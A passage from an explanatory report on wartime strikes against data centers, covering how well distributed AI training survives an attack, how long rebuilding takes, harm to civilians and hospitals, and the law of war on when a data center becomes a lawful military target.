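| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 5 data centers | About 65% of single-site speed |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants at once | Chips calculating 94.5% of the time |
| Google DeepMind (2026) | 12 billion | 4 US regions | Test scores match ordinary training in the company's experiments |
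| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 contributed machines | 63% of a centralized system's efficiency |

The percentages measure different things. Orion's 65 percent leaves out the pauses in which the machines synchronized their copies, which took about 18 percent of the time. Including them lowers the figure to about 53 percent. Orion was also a two-day test on 1.1 billion tokens, whereas Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion.

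Covenant-72B is still small by commercial standards. Training it took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. That is roughly a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. The computing used for training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that even if both trends continued, training over the internet would need about five and a half years to catch up.

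Spreading a training run over several sites doesn't always make it harder to stop. In the training method DiLoCo, every site holds the whole model, so if one is destroyed the others can continue. The system behind Pluralis-8B splits the model into seven stages and gives each machine only one. An attacker who destroyed every machine holding the same stage would halt the run, even if most of the other machines survived.

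Big developers still prefer one large campus when they can get one. Epoch AI points out that several sites require more permits and more complicated software, and that a future training method might need to move more data between sites than long-distance links can carry. Companies spread out mostly because they cannot find enough land and power in one place. Protection from attack is a side effect, and a network planned around spare electricity may have all its sites within reach of the same drones.

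### Inference splits easily

Sites running a trained model do not need to coordinate with each other, because each request is separate. A developer can copy the model's weights to every site and send requests to any site with spare capacity.

The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. They fit in the combined memory of one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, so an army could keep working copies in many ordinary buildings. But every copy gives spies another chance to steal the model.

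Losing sites hurts some users more than others. If an army needs a tenth of the combined capacity of ten equal sites, it could lose nine of them and still run everything it needs, provided the company operating them cut off civilian customers first.

Part of training can now be split up just as easily. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempted answers, software scores them, and chips adjust the model's parameters to favor the better ones. Writing the answers is inference, and machines can do it with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. For INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, the company Prime Intellect spread the answer-writing over more than 800 machines. This took four times as much computing as updating the parameters, according to Epoch AI.

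### How long rebuilding takes

An owner who has lost a whole site may need a new building, transformers, generators, a grid connection and chips. If it orders everything at once, the waits overlap and the slowest item sets the date:

time to restart = longest wait + installation and testing

| Item | Rough wait | What could shorten it after a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 1 to 2 years | An undamaged hall or an existing factory |
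| Large transformers | 2 to 4 years | A spare in storage |
| Large gas turbines | Several years | Smaller or rented units |
| Grid connection, 200 MW or more | Over 55 months in the US | Reusing the old connection |
| Accelerators | A few months to a year | Chips from the owner's other sites |

The grid figure is from Epoch AI. The others are approximate peacetime values from around 2025, when manufacturers of power equipment already had long backlogs. Individual projects can differ greatly from these values. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, got its first Colossus data center running in about four months by using an existing factory in Memphis. A government at war might give a damaged site priority, but bombing might also lengthen the waits.

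Suppose the building takes 12 months to replace, the transformers 30 and the chips 6, all in parallel, and installation and testing take another 2 months. The site then restarts after 32 months. If the owner has spare transformers in storage, the building becomes the slowest item and the site restarts after 14 months. Transformers cost very little compared with the chips they supply, so storing spares is one of the cheapest ways to limit the delay.

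The 55-month wait applies mainly to new sites. A bombed site normally keeps its right to draw power and may still have an intact line, which is a strong reason to rebuild there, even though the enemy already knows where it is. Moving somewhere safer could mean joining the queue for a new connection or generating power on site.

If a strike damages only the chillers or the substation, technicians can move the chips to any hall with enough power and cooling, as Yandex did with its supercomputers.

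### Replacing chips under export controls

The wait for chips depends heavily on the buyer. An American company can order more from Nvidia, rent from a cloud provider or move chips from another project. Russian companies cannot legally buy advanced American chips, because the United States has restricted their export to Russia since 2022.

Those supercomputers run on Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020. A few days after Ukraine's October attacks, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that Russia could not easily replace them and expected the strikes to set back its AI work. The machines survived, so the setback was smaller than it first appeared. If the drones had destroyed them, Yandex would have had to buy from smugglers, find second-hand machines or switch to other chips.

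The number of chips at stake was modest. An A100 peaks at 19.5 teraflops in the type of calculation that supercomputer rankings use, so the three machines' combined 50 petaflops correspond to:

50 petaflops ÷ 19.5 teraflops ≈ 2,600 chips

The real number must be higher, since no supercomputer runs at its theoretical peak. It is still tiny compared with Anthropic's New Carlisle site, which had the equivalent of about 300,000 newer H100s in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Yandex's only supercomputers run on a few thousand old chips, a number Anthropic could lose with little disruption.

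Chinese chips are one alternative, but switching to them takes time because engineers have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. China is also short of chips, so it is unlikely to have many to spare for a neighbor. Huawei's Horinger data center, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, though one site is not a measure of China's total output.

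Ordinary servers can also become scarce after an attack. The Insider reports that after the strikes on Yandex, market participants expected other cloud companies to order more servers too, which would push up prices in the fourth quarter. Yandex had already raised some cloud prices in May because of equipment costs.

### What survives a strike

A strike on a data center destroys machines, but not necessarily what the developer has learned from using them. Model weights survive if copies are stored elsewhere, and the weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a single large hard drive. The code takes up much less space, and the engineers who know how to train the next model may work in another city.

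An unfinished model can survive too. Chips fail so often in large training runs that developers regularly save checkpoints, snapshots from which they can resume. When Meta trained Llama 3 with 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, as Avraham and colleagues note. A checkpoint is larger than the finished weights because it also includes the training software's running averages. For a trillion-parameter model, a common setup needs about 14 terabytes:

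14 terabytes × 8 bits ÷ 10 gigabits per second ≈ 3 hours

So a developer could send a new checkpoint to another city every few hours over a business connection. If a missile hit the campus, the run would lose less than a day of work. A checkpoint stored only on the campus would be lost, as some of Amazon's and Yandex's customer data was. Training data and experimental results also survive only if they have been copied elsewhere.

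### Losing one campus of four

Suppose a developer trains a model on four equal campuses and expects the run to take 120 days. On day 60 an attacker destroys one campus. The other three have a recent checkpoint, and each can hold the whole model. The remaining work would have taken four campuses 60 days:

60 days × 4 campuses = 240 campus-days

240 campus-days ÷ 3 campuses = 80 days

The run finishes 20 days late. A strike on the first day would have delayed it by 40 days, and one near the end would have made almost no difference. Other arrangements give very different results:

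| Situation on day 60 | Delay to the run |
|---|---|
| Spare capacity equal to one campus | A few days to restart |
| No spare capacity, checkpoint survives | 20 days |
| No spare capacity, no checkpoint survives | 100 days |
| Everything was on one campus, and the developer waits for it to reopen | 14 to 32 months |

The last row uses the two rebuilding times from the example above. In practice, the developer would probably rent chips elsewhere long before rebuilding was finished, if anyone had enough to rent. The spare capacity in the first row could come from chips used for inference or research. A developer can usually divert these for a few months, leaving less computing for its customers or its other projects. Keeping an idle fifth campus instead would cost a quarter more.

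Dispersal can slow a run even without an attack. Extending Epoch AI's estimate for DiLoCo to four sites suggests that the run would need about 1.3 times as much compute to reach the same quality. This would add 36 days to the 120-day run, more than the 20 days lost to the strike. With dedicated fiber, dispersal would add at most 5 percent, or 6 days, so it makes much more sense for a company that can afford its own network.

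More campuses also give an attacker more targets, and the owner has to divide its guards and air defenses among them. If each site has an independent 5 percent chance of destruction, a developer with one campus has a 5 percent chance of losing everything. With four campuses, the chance of losing at least one rises to about 19 percent, but the chance of losing all four falls below one in 100,000. The average loss is 5 percent of capacity either way. As with availability zones, the sites' chances of destruction are not independent in war, and spreading the same defenses more thinly could raise the risk at each site.

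The developer still has a quarter less computing for its later work until it can buy replacements. The time this takes depends on how fast its capacity would have grown:

years to regain the lost quarter = ln(4 ÷ 3) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

If a strike destroys a quarter of a developer's computing capacity, a developer that doubles its capacity every year would recover in about five months, while one that grows by 10 percent a year would need about three years. If export controls keep a country's stock of chips from growing at all, the country may never recover.

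## What civilians lose when a data center is hit

A strike on a data center can kill or injure people nearby, cut off services, permanently destroy records, and pollute the air and water. The Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS) cites a conservative estimate of at least 27 attacks on data centers by October 17, 2026, in *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026). News reports describe the lost services in some detail but rarely mention pollution or hospital patients. The best evidence on patients comes from peacetime failures.

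### Deaths and injuries

On September 25, a Russian drone hit the Kyiv business center that housed Datagroup's data center, killing four people and injuring seven, including a child. Rescuers found three of the dead in a parking lot outside, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Datagroup said none of its employees were hurt, so most of the victims were probably passersby or other tenants' employees.

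Two days later, Russian forces struck a data center in Kyiv twice in one morning. President Volodymyr Zelensky said three people were hurt, two of them children, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children* (2026). The Ukrainian news site Holovne v Ukraini reported that the first strike caused all three injuries.

| Strike, 2026 | Building | Killed | Injured |
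|---|---|---|---|
| September 25, Kyiv | Business center with a Datagroup data center | 4 | 7 |
| September 27, Kyiv | Data center, hit twice | None reported | 3 |
| September 28, Kyiv | National Academy of Sciences | 1 | 3 |
| October 8, Sasovo | Yandex data center | 0 | 0 |

The table includes the Academy of Sciences only for comparison. People trapped by the fire there tried to climb out of the windows. A telecom company's office is nearby, but Meduza does not mention a data center in the building, so the casualties there should not be counted as data center deaths. Officials also reported casualties at an office building in Dnipro that day but did not name its tenants, so it is unclear whether those should be counted.

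The Sasovo strike started a fire but injured nobody, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Large data centers employ few people for their size, and the public has no reason to be inside. But a data center in a city office building shares the building and parking lot with other businesses and their visitors, so the same weapon can kill far more people there than at a large separate site.

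### Payments, taxis and air raid warnings

In the Gulf, the March strikes disrupted the taxi and delivery app Careem, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, and the business software provider Snowflake, according to SMEX. RUSI also reports significant disruption to financial services in the Emirates and the wider region. SMEX warns that hospitals could lose access to patient records, give the wrong medication or miss operations, but it reports no such case from the Gulf.

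In Ukraine, an attack on September 23 damaged infrastructure belonging to two internet providers, Pavutyna and UTELS. About 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had internet problems afterward, according to the country's digital ministry. That figure does not cover the strike on Datagroup two days later. Russia has since destroyed a Datagroup data center in Kyiv with a ballistic missile, and the company said the center could not be restored, according to the Ukrainian news site Rakurs.

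Losing an internet connection in a city under bombardment can be dangerous. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said the strikes disrupted access to air raid warnings on mobile phones. Someone who misses a warning may not reach shelter in time and could die in a later attack on an unrelated target. Sirens and television can also warn people, but the strike on Cosmonova took several television channels off the air.

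An outage can also cost people their income. DIESL points out that many Ukrainians work remotely, some for foreign customers, and that soldiers use the internet to stay in touch with their families. TechSpot cites an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, which reports that Ukrainian officials saw no sign of damage to military or state communications. If the officials are right, civilians bore most of the harm, though a government at war has good reason not to admit military damage.

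The Yandex outages affected more kinds of services, because millions of Russians use the company's products every day (Benson, 2026, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*). Some users of Yandex Pay, its payment service, found their money frozen. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) quotes one who wrote, "All my money’s on Yandex, so I have no money for food." Yandex replied that the funds were safe but could not say when everything would work again. The freeze was most serious for users who had no cash or account at another bank.

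The strikes also disrupted the app of the restaurant chain Vkusno i Tochka, several news sites, the property portal Cian and the website of St. Petersburg's Pulkovo airport. The national volunteering platform, dobro.ru, was still down when DIESL wrote about it in mid-October. Outside Russia, people in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food through Yandex, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar problems.

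The most worrying failure involved continuous glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear to track their blood sugar. A sensor under the skin sends readings to a phone, and some systems forward them online to parents or doctors. Meduza reports problems with these online services but no injuries. Many users could probably still read the sensor directly or do a finger-prick test. A child whose parents rely on the app's alarm at night would be at greater risk.

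### Records that never come back

Data lost in a strike may be gone for good, even after service returns. Amazon and Yandex have not published whose data they lost. The harm depends on what the files contained and whether anyone can recreate them. A shop that loses its inventory records can count its stock again. A clinic that loses its only record of a patient's allergies can ask the patient, who may not remember them all. If the clinic loses its only copy of last year's scan of a tumor, no new scan can show how the tumor looked then.

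A fire in South Korea shows how much a government can lose at a single site. On September 26, 2025, lithium-ion backup batteries caught fire at a government data center in Daejeon. BeBeez reports that the fire disrupted 647 government systems for nearly a week, that recovery took almost a month, and that the damage came to 22.4 billion won (about $17 million). These figures come from an article that quotes an executive of a battery safety company, and the damage estimate is so low that it almost certainly excludes the time that citizens and officials lost.

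The fire also destroyed G-Drive, a storage service for civil servants' working files. It held about 858 terabytes and had no copy outside the building. The published figures for the fire cover only systems and money, so they don't show whether any patients were harmed.

### From a lost hall to a missed transplant

A failure in London gives a much clearer picture of what happens to patients. On July 19, 2022, the temperature in London reached 40°C, and both data centers of the hospital trust Guy's and St Thomas' failed. The trust later investigated the failure and published its findings. Guy’s and St Thomas’ (2023) describes how the loss of the computers spread to patient care, and at each step something could have stopped it:

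1. **The data halls overheated.** The two data centers were meant to back each other up, but the same heat disabled both. A third copy in a cooler place could have kept the hospitals' systems running.
2. **Doctors and nurses lost 371 computer systems.** They could no longer open patient records, prescribe electronically or order tests in the usual way. A quick restart would have limited the harm, but recovery took several weeks because the systems were old and interconnected, and few people understood them in detail.
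3. **The hospitals switched to paper.** Handwritten notes and paper orders kept most care going. Some services had to stop completely because paper could not replace the computers.
4. **The trust postponed treatment or sent patients elsewhere.** Other hospitals in southeast London took some of the patients who needed heart or blood vessel surgery, transplants and other specialist care. Two hospitals in the same trust, Royal Brompton and Harefield, could help because they had separate data centers.
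5. **A patient missed a pancreas transplant.** Staff could not safely monitor the patient's vital signs without the computers, according to a summary of the trust's report by Patient Safety Learning. The patient later had a successful operation.

If the loss of a data center forces a hospital to cancel operations, another hospital cannot always perform them in time. A routine knee operation can wait several weeks, but a donated pancreas normally has to reach its recipient within about half a day. Another hospital can do the transplant only if it has a free surgical team and the patient can get there quickly.

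The trust compared its work in the two weeks to July 31 with its usual levels for July:

| Type of care | Share of the usual level |
|---|---|
| Outpatient appointments | 84% |
| Planned surgical admissions | 71% |
| Diagnostic tests | 68% |
| Referrals received | 64% |

At those rates, a hospital that normally admits 1,000 patients for planned surgery would admit 290 fewer. The computer failure may not have caused all of that drop, because the first of the two weeks included the heatwave, which may have kept some patients at home.

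By January 2023, Guy's and St Thomas' had found one case of moderate harm, the missed transplant, and no serious harm. Patient Safety Learning reports another 20 cases of low harm. The trust credited its staff with preventing serious harm.

These findings show that losing a data center can harm patients, but they probably understate how much. The independently chaired review of patient harm was unfinished when the trust published its report. Such a review may also miss slow effects. If a lost test result delays a cancer diagnosis by two months, the harm may not appear for years, and perhaps nobody will connect it to the outage.

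### Larger studies of hospital outages

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Technicians had to repair each affected machine by hand. A study of the failure covers 2,232 American hospitals, compared with a single trust in the London case.

Tully, Rao and colleagues could measure the effect in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) because they were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses to detect ransomware, malicious software that locks computers until the victim pays. They checked the addresses every three hours and recorded an outage when the number of responses differed from the previous two weeks' average by at least two standard deviations. They also checked the connections through which other programs request patient records.

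The researchers detected disruptions at 759 hospitals, or 34 percent. Coincidence is unlikely because the connections to patient records had failed about 6 times a day over the previous two weeks but failed 128 times on the day of the update.

Of the 1,098 services that failed, the researchers judged that 239 directly affected patient care. These included systems for viewing patient records and scans and for monitoring babies' heartbeats during labor. Another 631 were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. About 58 percent of outages ended within six hours, and 8 percent lasted more than 48 hours.

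The study measured only whether computers responded, so it did not show that any patient was harmed. Hospital staff might still have been able to use a record system that was unreachable from outside. The scans could also miss systems in the cloud or behind firewalls, and the sample included only hospitals that use record software from the company Epic. Tully and colleagues note that unplanned outages are associated with more medical errors, but that broadly applicable data on patient outcomes are lacking.

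The WannaCry ransomware attack hit English hospitals in 2017. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* found that infected hospitals treated significantly fewer patients and that five had to divert emergency cases. It found no increase in deaths but calls mortality a crude measure of harm.

A hospital's death count can miss harm to patients when a data center is hit. If a hospital normally has 100 deaths a month, chance alone makes that number vary by about 10 in either direction (the square root of 100), so five additional deaths would not stand out. The count would also not include a patient left in pain for a month or sent home with the wrong drug.

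Harm can also occur at hospitals that were not attacked. Tully and colleagues cite research that linked a ransomware attack to more cardiac arrests, and worse outcomes from them, at neighboring hospitals. The likely reason is that those hospitals had to take the diverted patients. In 2016, a laboratory system failure strained two large English teaching hospitals for three weeks because one was running tests for the other, according to *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*.

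The London and WannaCry evidence suggests that most patients get through an outage if staff can work on paper and nearby hospitals have room. War makes both conditions less likely. Nearby hospitals may be full of the wounded, and the enemy may attack the backup site too. After the CrowdStrike failure, most hospitals could restart within hours because their data and machines were intact, but a hospital whose only servers burn has to find new ones first.

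A strike on a data center does not normally cut off a hospital's electricity. *When disasters strike the emergency department* notes that hospital power failures have caused deaths, and that losing power can disable critical care equipment, elevators and communications all at once. If a raid hits the grid and a data center on the same night, the damage to the grid is probably the greater danger to patients.

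### Smoke, fuel and batteries

People who live near a data center may breathe smoke from a strike on it even if they never use its services. After the October 11 strike, smoke covered the city of Vladimir, according to the Ukrainian news site DonPress. CEOBS has published a photograph of smoke rising at night behind apartment blocks, and warns that data centers are often in populated areas. It says the pollution risks are poorly understood and that coverage of the recent attacks has focused on lost services.

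Without measurements from the bombed sites, the hazards have to be inferred from what data centers contain and from accidental fires. Backup batteries are one concern. In 2025, lithium-ion batteries at a data center in Hillsboro, Oregon, burned for five hours and gave off toxic smoke, according to BeBeez. Firefighters had to let them burn out because ordinary methods did not stop the fire. A battery fire in Singapore in 2024 lasted two days. Burning lithium-ion cells can release hydrogen fluoride, a gas that damages the lungs, and burning cable insulation can add other irritating gases. How much gas reaches people nearby depends on the wind, the distance and the size of the fire.

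Diesel for the backup generators is another hazard. An executive of the data center company Equinix once said it was prepared to run on diesel in Europe for up to a week, according to New Private Markets' *We need to talk about data centres’ dark side*. A large generator burns roughly 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, so a site drawing 10 megawatts would need:

10,000 kW × 168 hours × 0.27 liters ≈ 450,000 liters

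That is about 13 full tanker trucks of fuel. Many sites keep less and rely on deliveries, but even a day's supply would be about 65,000 liters. If a strike ruptures the tanks, the fuel can feed a fire or soak into the soil and groundwater.

Firefighting can spread pollution too, because water sprayed on burning electronics carries soot and metals into drains unless someone contains it. Some cooling systems and fire suppressants also contain PFAS, a group of more than 15,000 synthetic chemicals that break down very slowly, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *Report says data centres may add to PFAS pollution pressures*. That analysis covers ordinary operation, so it does not show how much a strike would release. Tests of the air, soil and runoff would help establish the danger if done soon after a fire, since smoke disperses within days and rain can wash away other evidence.

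## When a data center becomes a lawful target

An attacker must establish that a data center is a military objective before weighing the harm to patients, customers and neighbors. If it is a civilian object, the attacker may not strike it, even if the building is empty and few people rely on its services. The law has no category in between, so a data center that serves both an army and a hospital must be classified as either a military objective or a civilian object.

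### The test in Article 52(2)

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I sets two conditions for a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. In *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, Schmitt (2026) emphasizes that an object must meet both conditions.

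A data center contributes to military action by its nature if it is part of a military system, like the server room of a command bunker. It contributes by its location if it stands on a military base or on ground that troops need to hold. Neither applies to most commercial data centers, so their status depends on their use (what they do now) or their purpose (what the enemy intends to do with them later).

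Authorities disagree on how close the contribution must be to the fighting. The US Defense Department's law of war manual says it need not be direct or proximate. A Harvard manual on air and missile warfare requires it to be actual and discernible, while a study group of the International Law Association calls for a close link between the object and the fighting. According to Just Security, this requirement is fairly easy to meet, and the second condition will probably decide more cases.

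Under that condition, the attacker must be able to name a concrete military gain. The gain may come later, but the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol excludes gains that are only potential or indeterminate. A primer by Michael Schmitt, discussed in Davit Khachatryan's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (Lieber Institute, 2026), also does not count damage to the enemy's economy or morale as such a gain.

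### One building at a time

Khachatryan examines Ukraine's drone strikes on Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. Since mid-July 2026, Ukrainian drones have struck more than 20 of its roughly 200 major warehouses and logistics sites. Khachatryan argues that Ukraine has to justify each strike separately. If drone parts for the Russian army pass through one warehouse, that warehouse may be a military objective, but sharing an owner with it does not make another warehouse a target. A commander may use evidence from earlier cases, but would need very strong evidence to generalize from them to all 200 or so sites.

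The same reasoning applies to cloud companies. Army software in Yandex's Kaluga data center would not make its Sasovo data center a target.

Software that moves between machines makes it difficult to identify even the right building. Sävland (2026), in *Vilken server får jag bekämpa?*, imagines a brigade in the far north of Scandinavia that has traced an enemy service that combines sensor data for commanders and weapons crews. The service runs on a commercial cloud that also hosts civilian services and can move the computation between physical servers. The brigade does not know whether it has found one server, several servers or a whole data center.

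A bomb cannot destroy just one server rack, and the prevailing view treats the whole building as a military objective once it meets the legal test for one. Lawyers disagree about how to count damage to the civilian servers inside. An attacker still needs evidence that the military service it is targeting runs in that building and not in one 50 kilometers away.

### Six uses of a data center

The table applies both conditions to six possible grounds for attacking a data center.

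| Ground for the attack | Effective contribution | Definite military advantage |
|---|---|---|
| It runs an army's targeting software | Yes | Usually, but less if the software can quickly move |
| It stores military intelligence | Yes | Disputed if other copies exist |
| It processes soldiers' pay | Disputable | Doubtful without proof of an effect on operations |
| It trained a model that now runs elsewhere | No | No |
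| Its owner has a military contract, but this site does no military work | No, unless the army plans to use this site | No, unless that plan is firm enough |
| Its owner pays taxes to the enemy state | No, on the ICRC's view | No, on the usual view that the gain must be military |

Targeting software is the clearest case. In the war with Iran, AI-assisted systems reportedly helped US forces identify, locate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about 42 an hour (Buzatu, 2026, *Bombing Clouds*). At that rate, a strike that caused a six-hour outage would delay the processing of about 250 targets, an obvious military gain for the other side. If the software restarted at another site within ten minutes, the strike would delay about seven.

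The same issue arises when stored intelligence has been copied. Just Security argues that destroying one copy still offers a definite, though limited, advantage. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach at the US Military Academy, disagree in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They write that a server full of sensitive satellite images may contribute to military action, but destroying it might not provide the necessary advantage if the same images are stored elsewhere.

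Alcala and Nasu seem right about a single strike that leaves the enemy's analysts working as before, since it is hard to say what the attacker has gained. The assessment changes if the attacker plans to destroy every copy of the data. Several states, including the United Kingdom, declared when they joined the Protocol that they judge the military advantage from an attack as a whole, not from its separate parts.

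Military payroll data, which CSIS says was held in Bank Sepah's bombed data center in Tehran, is harder to classify. Just Security gives personnel files on civilian employees with no military role, such as park rangers working for the US Army Corps of Engineers, as an example of data that contributes nothing to military action. Soldiers' pay is closer to the fighting, but it doesn't help anyone aim a weapon or move a unit. Late salaries could lower morale, which is a psychological effect, or cause desertions, but an attacker would need evidence that desertions were likely. The payroll alone therefore looks like a weak basis for the strike, although the building may have had other military uses.

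Whether a data center is a lawful target depends on its current use, not its past work, according to Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School. He spoke to The Intercept about the Indiana campus where Amazon runs some 500,000 chips for Anthropic. The campus helped build Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which US forces reportedly used to speed up airstrikes on Iran. Kalpouzos said the campus could be a target if, when the bomb hits, it is training the model for military operations, for instance by improving how it classifies objects.

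That distinction will often be hard to apply, because developers keep updating their models and may sell the same update to an army and an insurance company. Work on a general chatbot does not contribute to military action just because soldiers will be among its users. The attacker would need to connect the training at that site to a particular military use.

A company's military contract is also weak evidence that a particular data center is a lawful target. According to Just Security, the data center itself has to serve the military, so Amazon's contract with the military does not settle the question. Kalpouzos says that a center supporting the Pentagon's joint cloud contract can lawfully be targeted. The two positions are compatible if "supporting" means doing work under the contract. If Amazon did all of that work in Virginia, the contract would not change the status of its data centers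 in Bahrain.

### Industries that pay for a war

The table's last row reflects an old dispute. Under the US manual, economic objects such as power stations and oil refineries can be military objectives if they belong to industries that support or sustain the enemy's war effort. American lawyers trace the idea to the Civil War, when Union forces destroyed cotton that the Confederacy sold abroad to buy weapons. An army can need money as much as ammunition, and destroying the source of that money might end a war sooner.

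Critics accept a weapons factory as a target, but not a business whose only link to the fighting is money. According to an ICRC commentary, "military action" does not include merely sustaining the economy behind the fighting. Khachatryan adds that otherwise almost any productive business in a country at war would qualify as a target. Poland has described Wildberries as Russia's largest taxpayer. Ukrainian analysts present the strikes on its warehouses as damaging the budget that pays for the invasion, but the same reasoning would allow Russia to bomb a Ukrainian supermarket chain.

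A 2005 ruling gives the broader view some support. The commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia found that Ethiopia had lawfully bombed an Eritrean power station, and it counted pressure to end the war as a military advantage. But the station was also meant to supply a port with naval facilities, so the ruling did not depend on economic pressure alone. Khachatryan finds the commission's position somewhat blurred and maintains that coercing an enemy to negotiate is not a definite military advantage.

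The broader view would reach much further for data centers than for oil, because a large cloud company serves nearly every industry. If keeping the economy going made a data center a target, every large commercial data center in a country at war would be one. The critics have the better argument, particularly because Article 52(2) requires a military advantage in addition to a contribution. A data center that runs a missile factory's production line is different because it helps make the weapons.

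### How certain a future use must be

An army that expects to lose its own servers may plan to move its software to a commercial site. The enemy does not have to wait for the move before attacking the site, because Article 52(2) covers an object's purpose, meaning its intended future use, as well as its current use. Lawyers disagree about how much evidence of the plan the enemy needs.

Just Security argues that the military must be almost certain to use the site. Khachatryan asks whether a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, could conclude that the object will be used for military purposes. Neither speculation nor mere suitability for such use is enough. Khachatryan argues that the Wildberries warehouse does not become a target because the company's sellers offer drone parts that a soldier might buy, since a soldier might buy from any shop that sells useful electronics.

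Alcala and Nasu read "purpose" much more broadly. They argue that owning a data center's equipment, or having a contract for its military use, can be enough to show what an enemy intends. They also think privately owned servers could qualify because of their capabilities, for example if they are powerful enough to simulate battles in real time. In support, they point out that states have long treated oil refineries and some other infrastructure as military targets because of their design or military potential.

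The capability argument is too broad because AI chips are general-purpose. A data hall that can train a model to translate novels can usually train one to find tanks in photographs. If capability were enough, nearly every AI campus in a country at war would meet the first condition. Alcala and Nasu warn against presuming that such sites are targets. Under their view of military advantage, even a valuable computer may not qualify if the enemy has plenty of alternatives.

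Under the broad view, this limit could expose a poorer country's few machines to attack while protecting many of a richer country's. The United States has so many AI campuses that losing one might make no military difference, whereas Yandex's three supercomputers would be hard for Russia to replace. On the stricter view, neither country's machines are targets until there is good evidence of actual or planned military use.

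### When the attacker is unsure

Under Article 52(3) of the Protocol, an attacker who is unsure whether an object that normally serves civilians is contributing to military action must presume that it isn't. The Defense Department added a similar presumption to the US manual in 2023.

The rule does not require certainty, and no treaty sets a percentage for how sure an attacker must be. Just Security lists factors that affect how much doubt is acceptable: how valuable the intended result is, how likely the attack is to achieve it, how uncertain the attacker is, and how much harm civilians would suffer if the attacker is wrong. A commander might therefore act on less evidence against software guiding missiles toward a city than against an archive of old reports.

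Suppose an army's software runs in one of ten identical commercial buildings and the enemy doesn't know which. A strike on any one of them would have a 90 percent chance of hitting a civilian object, and bombing all ten would hit nine civilian objects along with the software. The enemy therefore has to narrow the search before attacking.

Doubt about military use is a greater problem with data centers than with most targets. A surveillance drone can film trucks delivering shells to a warehouse, but not the software running in a data hall. Even the hall's owner may not know what the software is for. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute, a research center in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is often "technically opaque, even to providers themselves". Google executives worried internally that they would be unable to tell how the Israeli military was using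 the company's cloud.

Evidence also goes out of date. An intercepted message might prove that an army was using a building on Monday, but the army could have moved its software by Friday. Whether an attack is lawful depends on the information reasonably available to the commander at the time. A commander who relied on solid evidence may therefore have acted lawfully even if it proved wrong. Bombing a data center on a hunch is unlawful, even if the rubble turns out to contain military servers.

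The presumption makes military software harder to attack when it is hidden among civilians, so one objection is that it rewards armies for hiding it there. But the enemy often has other targets that are much easier to identify as military, such as the headquarters that receives the software's results and the launchers that use them. An army that hides its software this way also has duties toward the surrounding civilians under the rules on precautions.

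### Military work on commercial clouds

There is little doubt that some American cloud sites would qualify as lawful targets. The Intercept reports that Microsoft has two cloud regions exclusively for the US Defense Department, with data centers in Des Moines, Iowa, and in Northern Virginia. Oracle has Pentagon facilities in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia, and Amazon has similar regions at undisclosed locations. Google says the Pentagon uses both its ordinary public cloud and separate networks not connected to the internet, depending on how sensitive the data is.

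Israel relies more openly on shared services. Under a contract called Project Nimbus, Amazon and Google provide cloud computing to civilian agencies, the defense ministry and state-owned weapons companies. The intelligence unit that reportedly stored Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud also ran one of OpenAI's language models there, according to Just Security.

No public evidence establishes that the United States, Israel or any other state in the war did military work in the Amazon data centers that Iran hit in the Gulf. US rules require cloud companies to keep the Defense Department's data inside the United States or on the department's own premises, unless an authorized official permits otherwise. Just Security knows of no such permission for the Gulf sites and doubts that the department would want classified data there. It considers AI processing more likely than storage, if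 US forces used the sites at all, because nearby computers respond faster.

Claude connects Amazon to US forces indirectly. Reports suggest that the forces kept using Anthropic's software during the war, and Amazon is the main cloud provider for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. But Amazon has data centers on several continents, and the reports do not show that this work was done in the Emirates or Bahrain.

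### Iran's explanation

According to Just Security, Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. Taken literally, this is close to an admission that the strikes were illegal, because Iran had to identify the sites' role before attacking them.

The wording may be a poor translation. The Intercept describes the aim as highlighting the centers' role, which would imply that Iran thought it already knew what the centers did. That would remove the contradiction but not provide a legal basis, since publicity is not a military advantage. Iran would still need evidence about each building.

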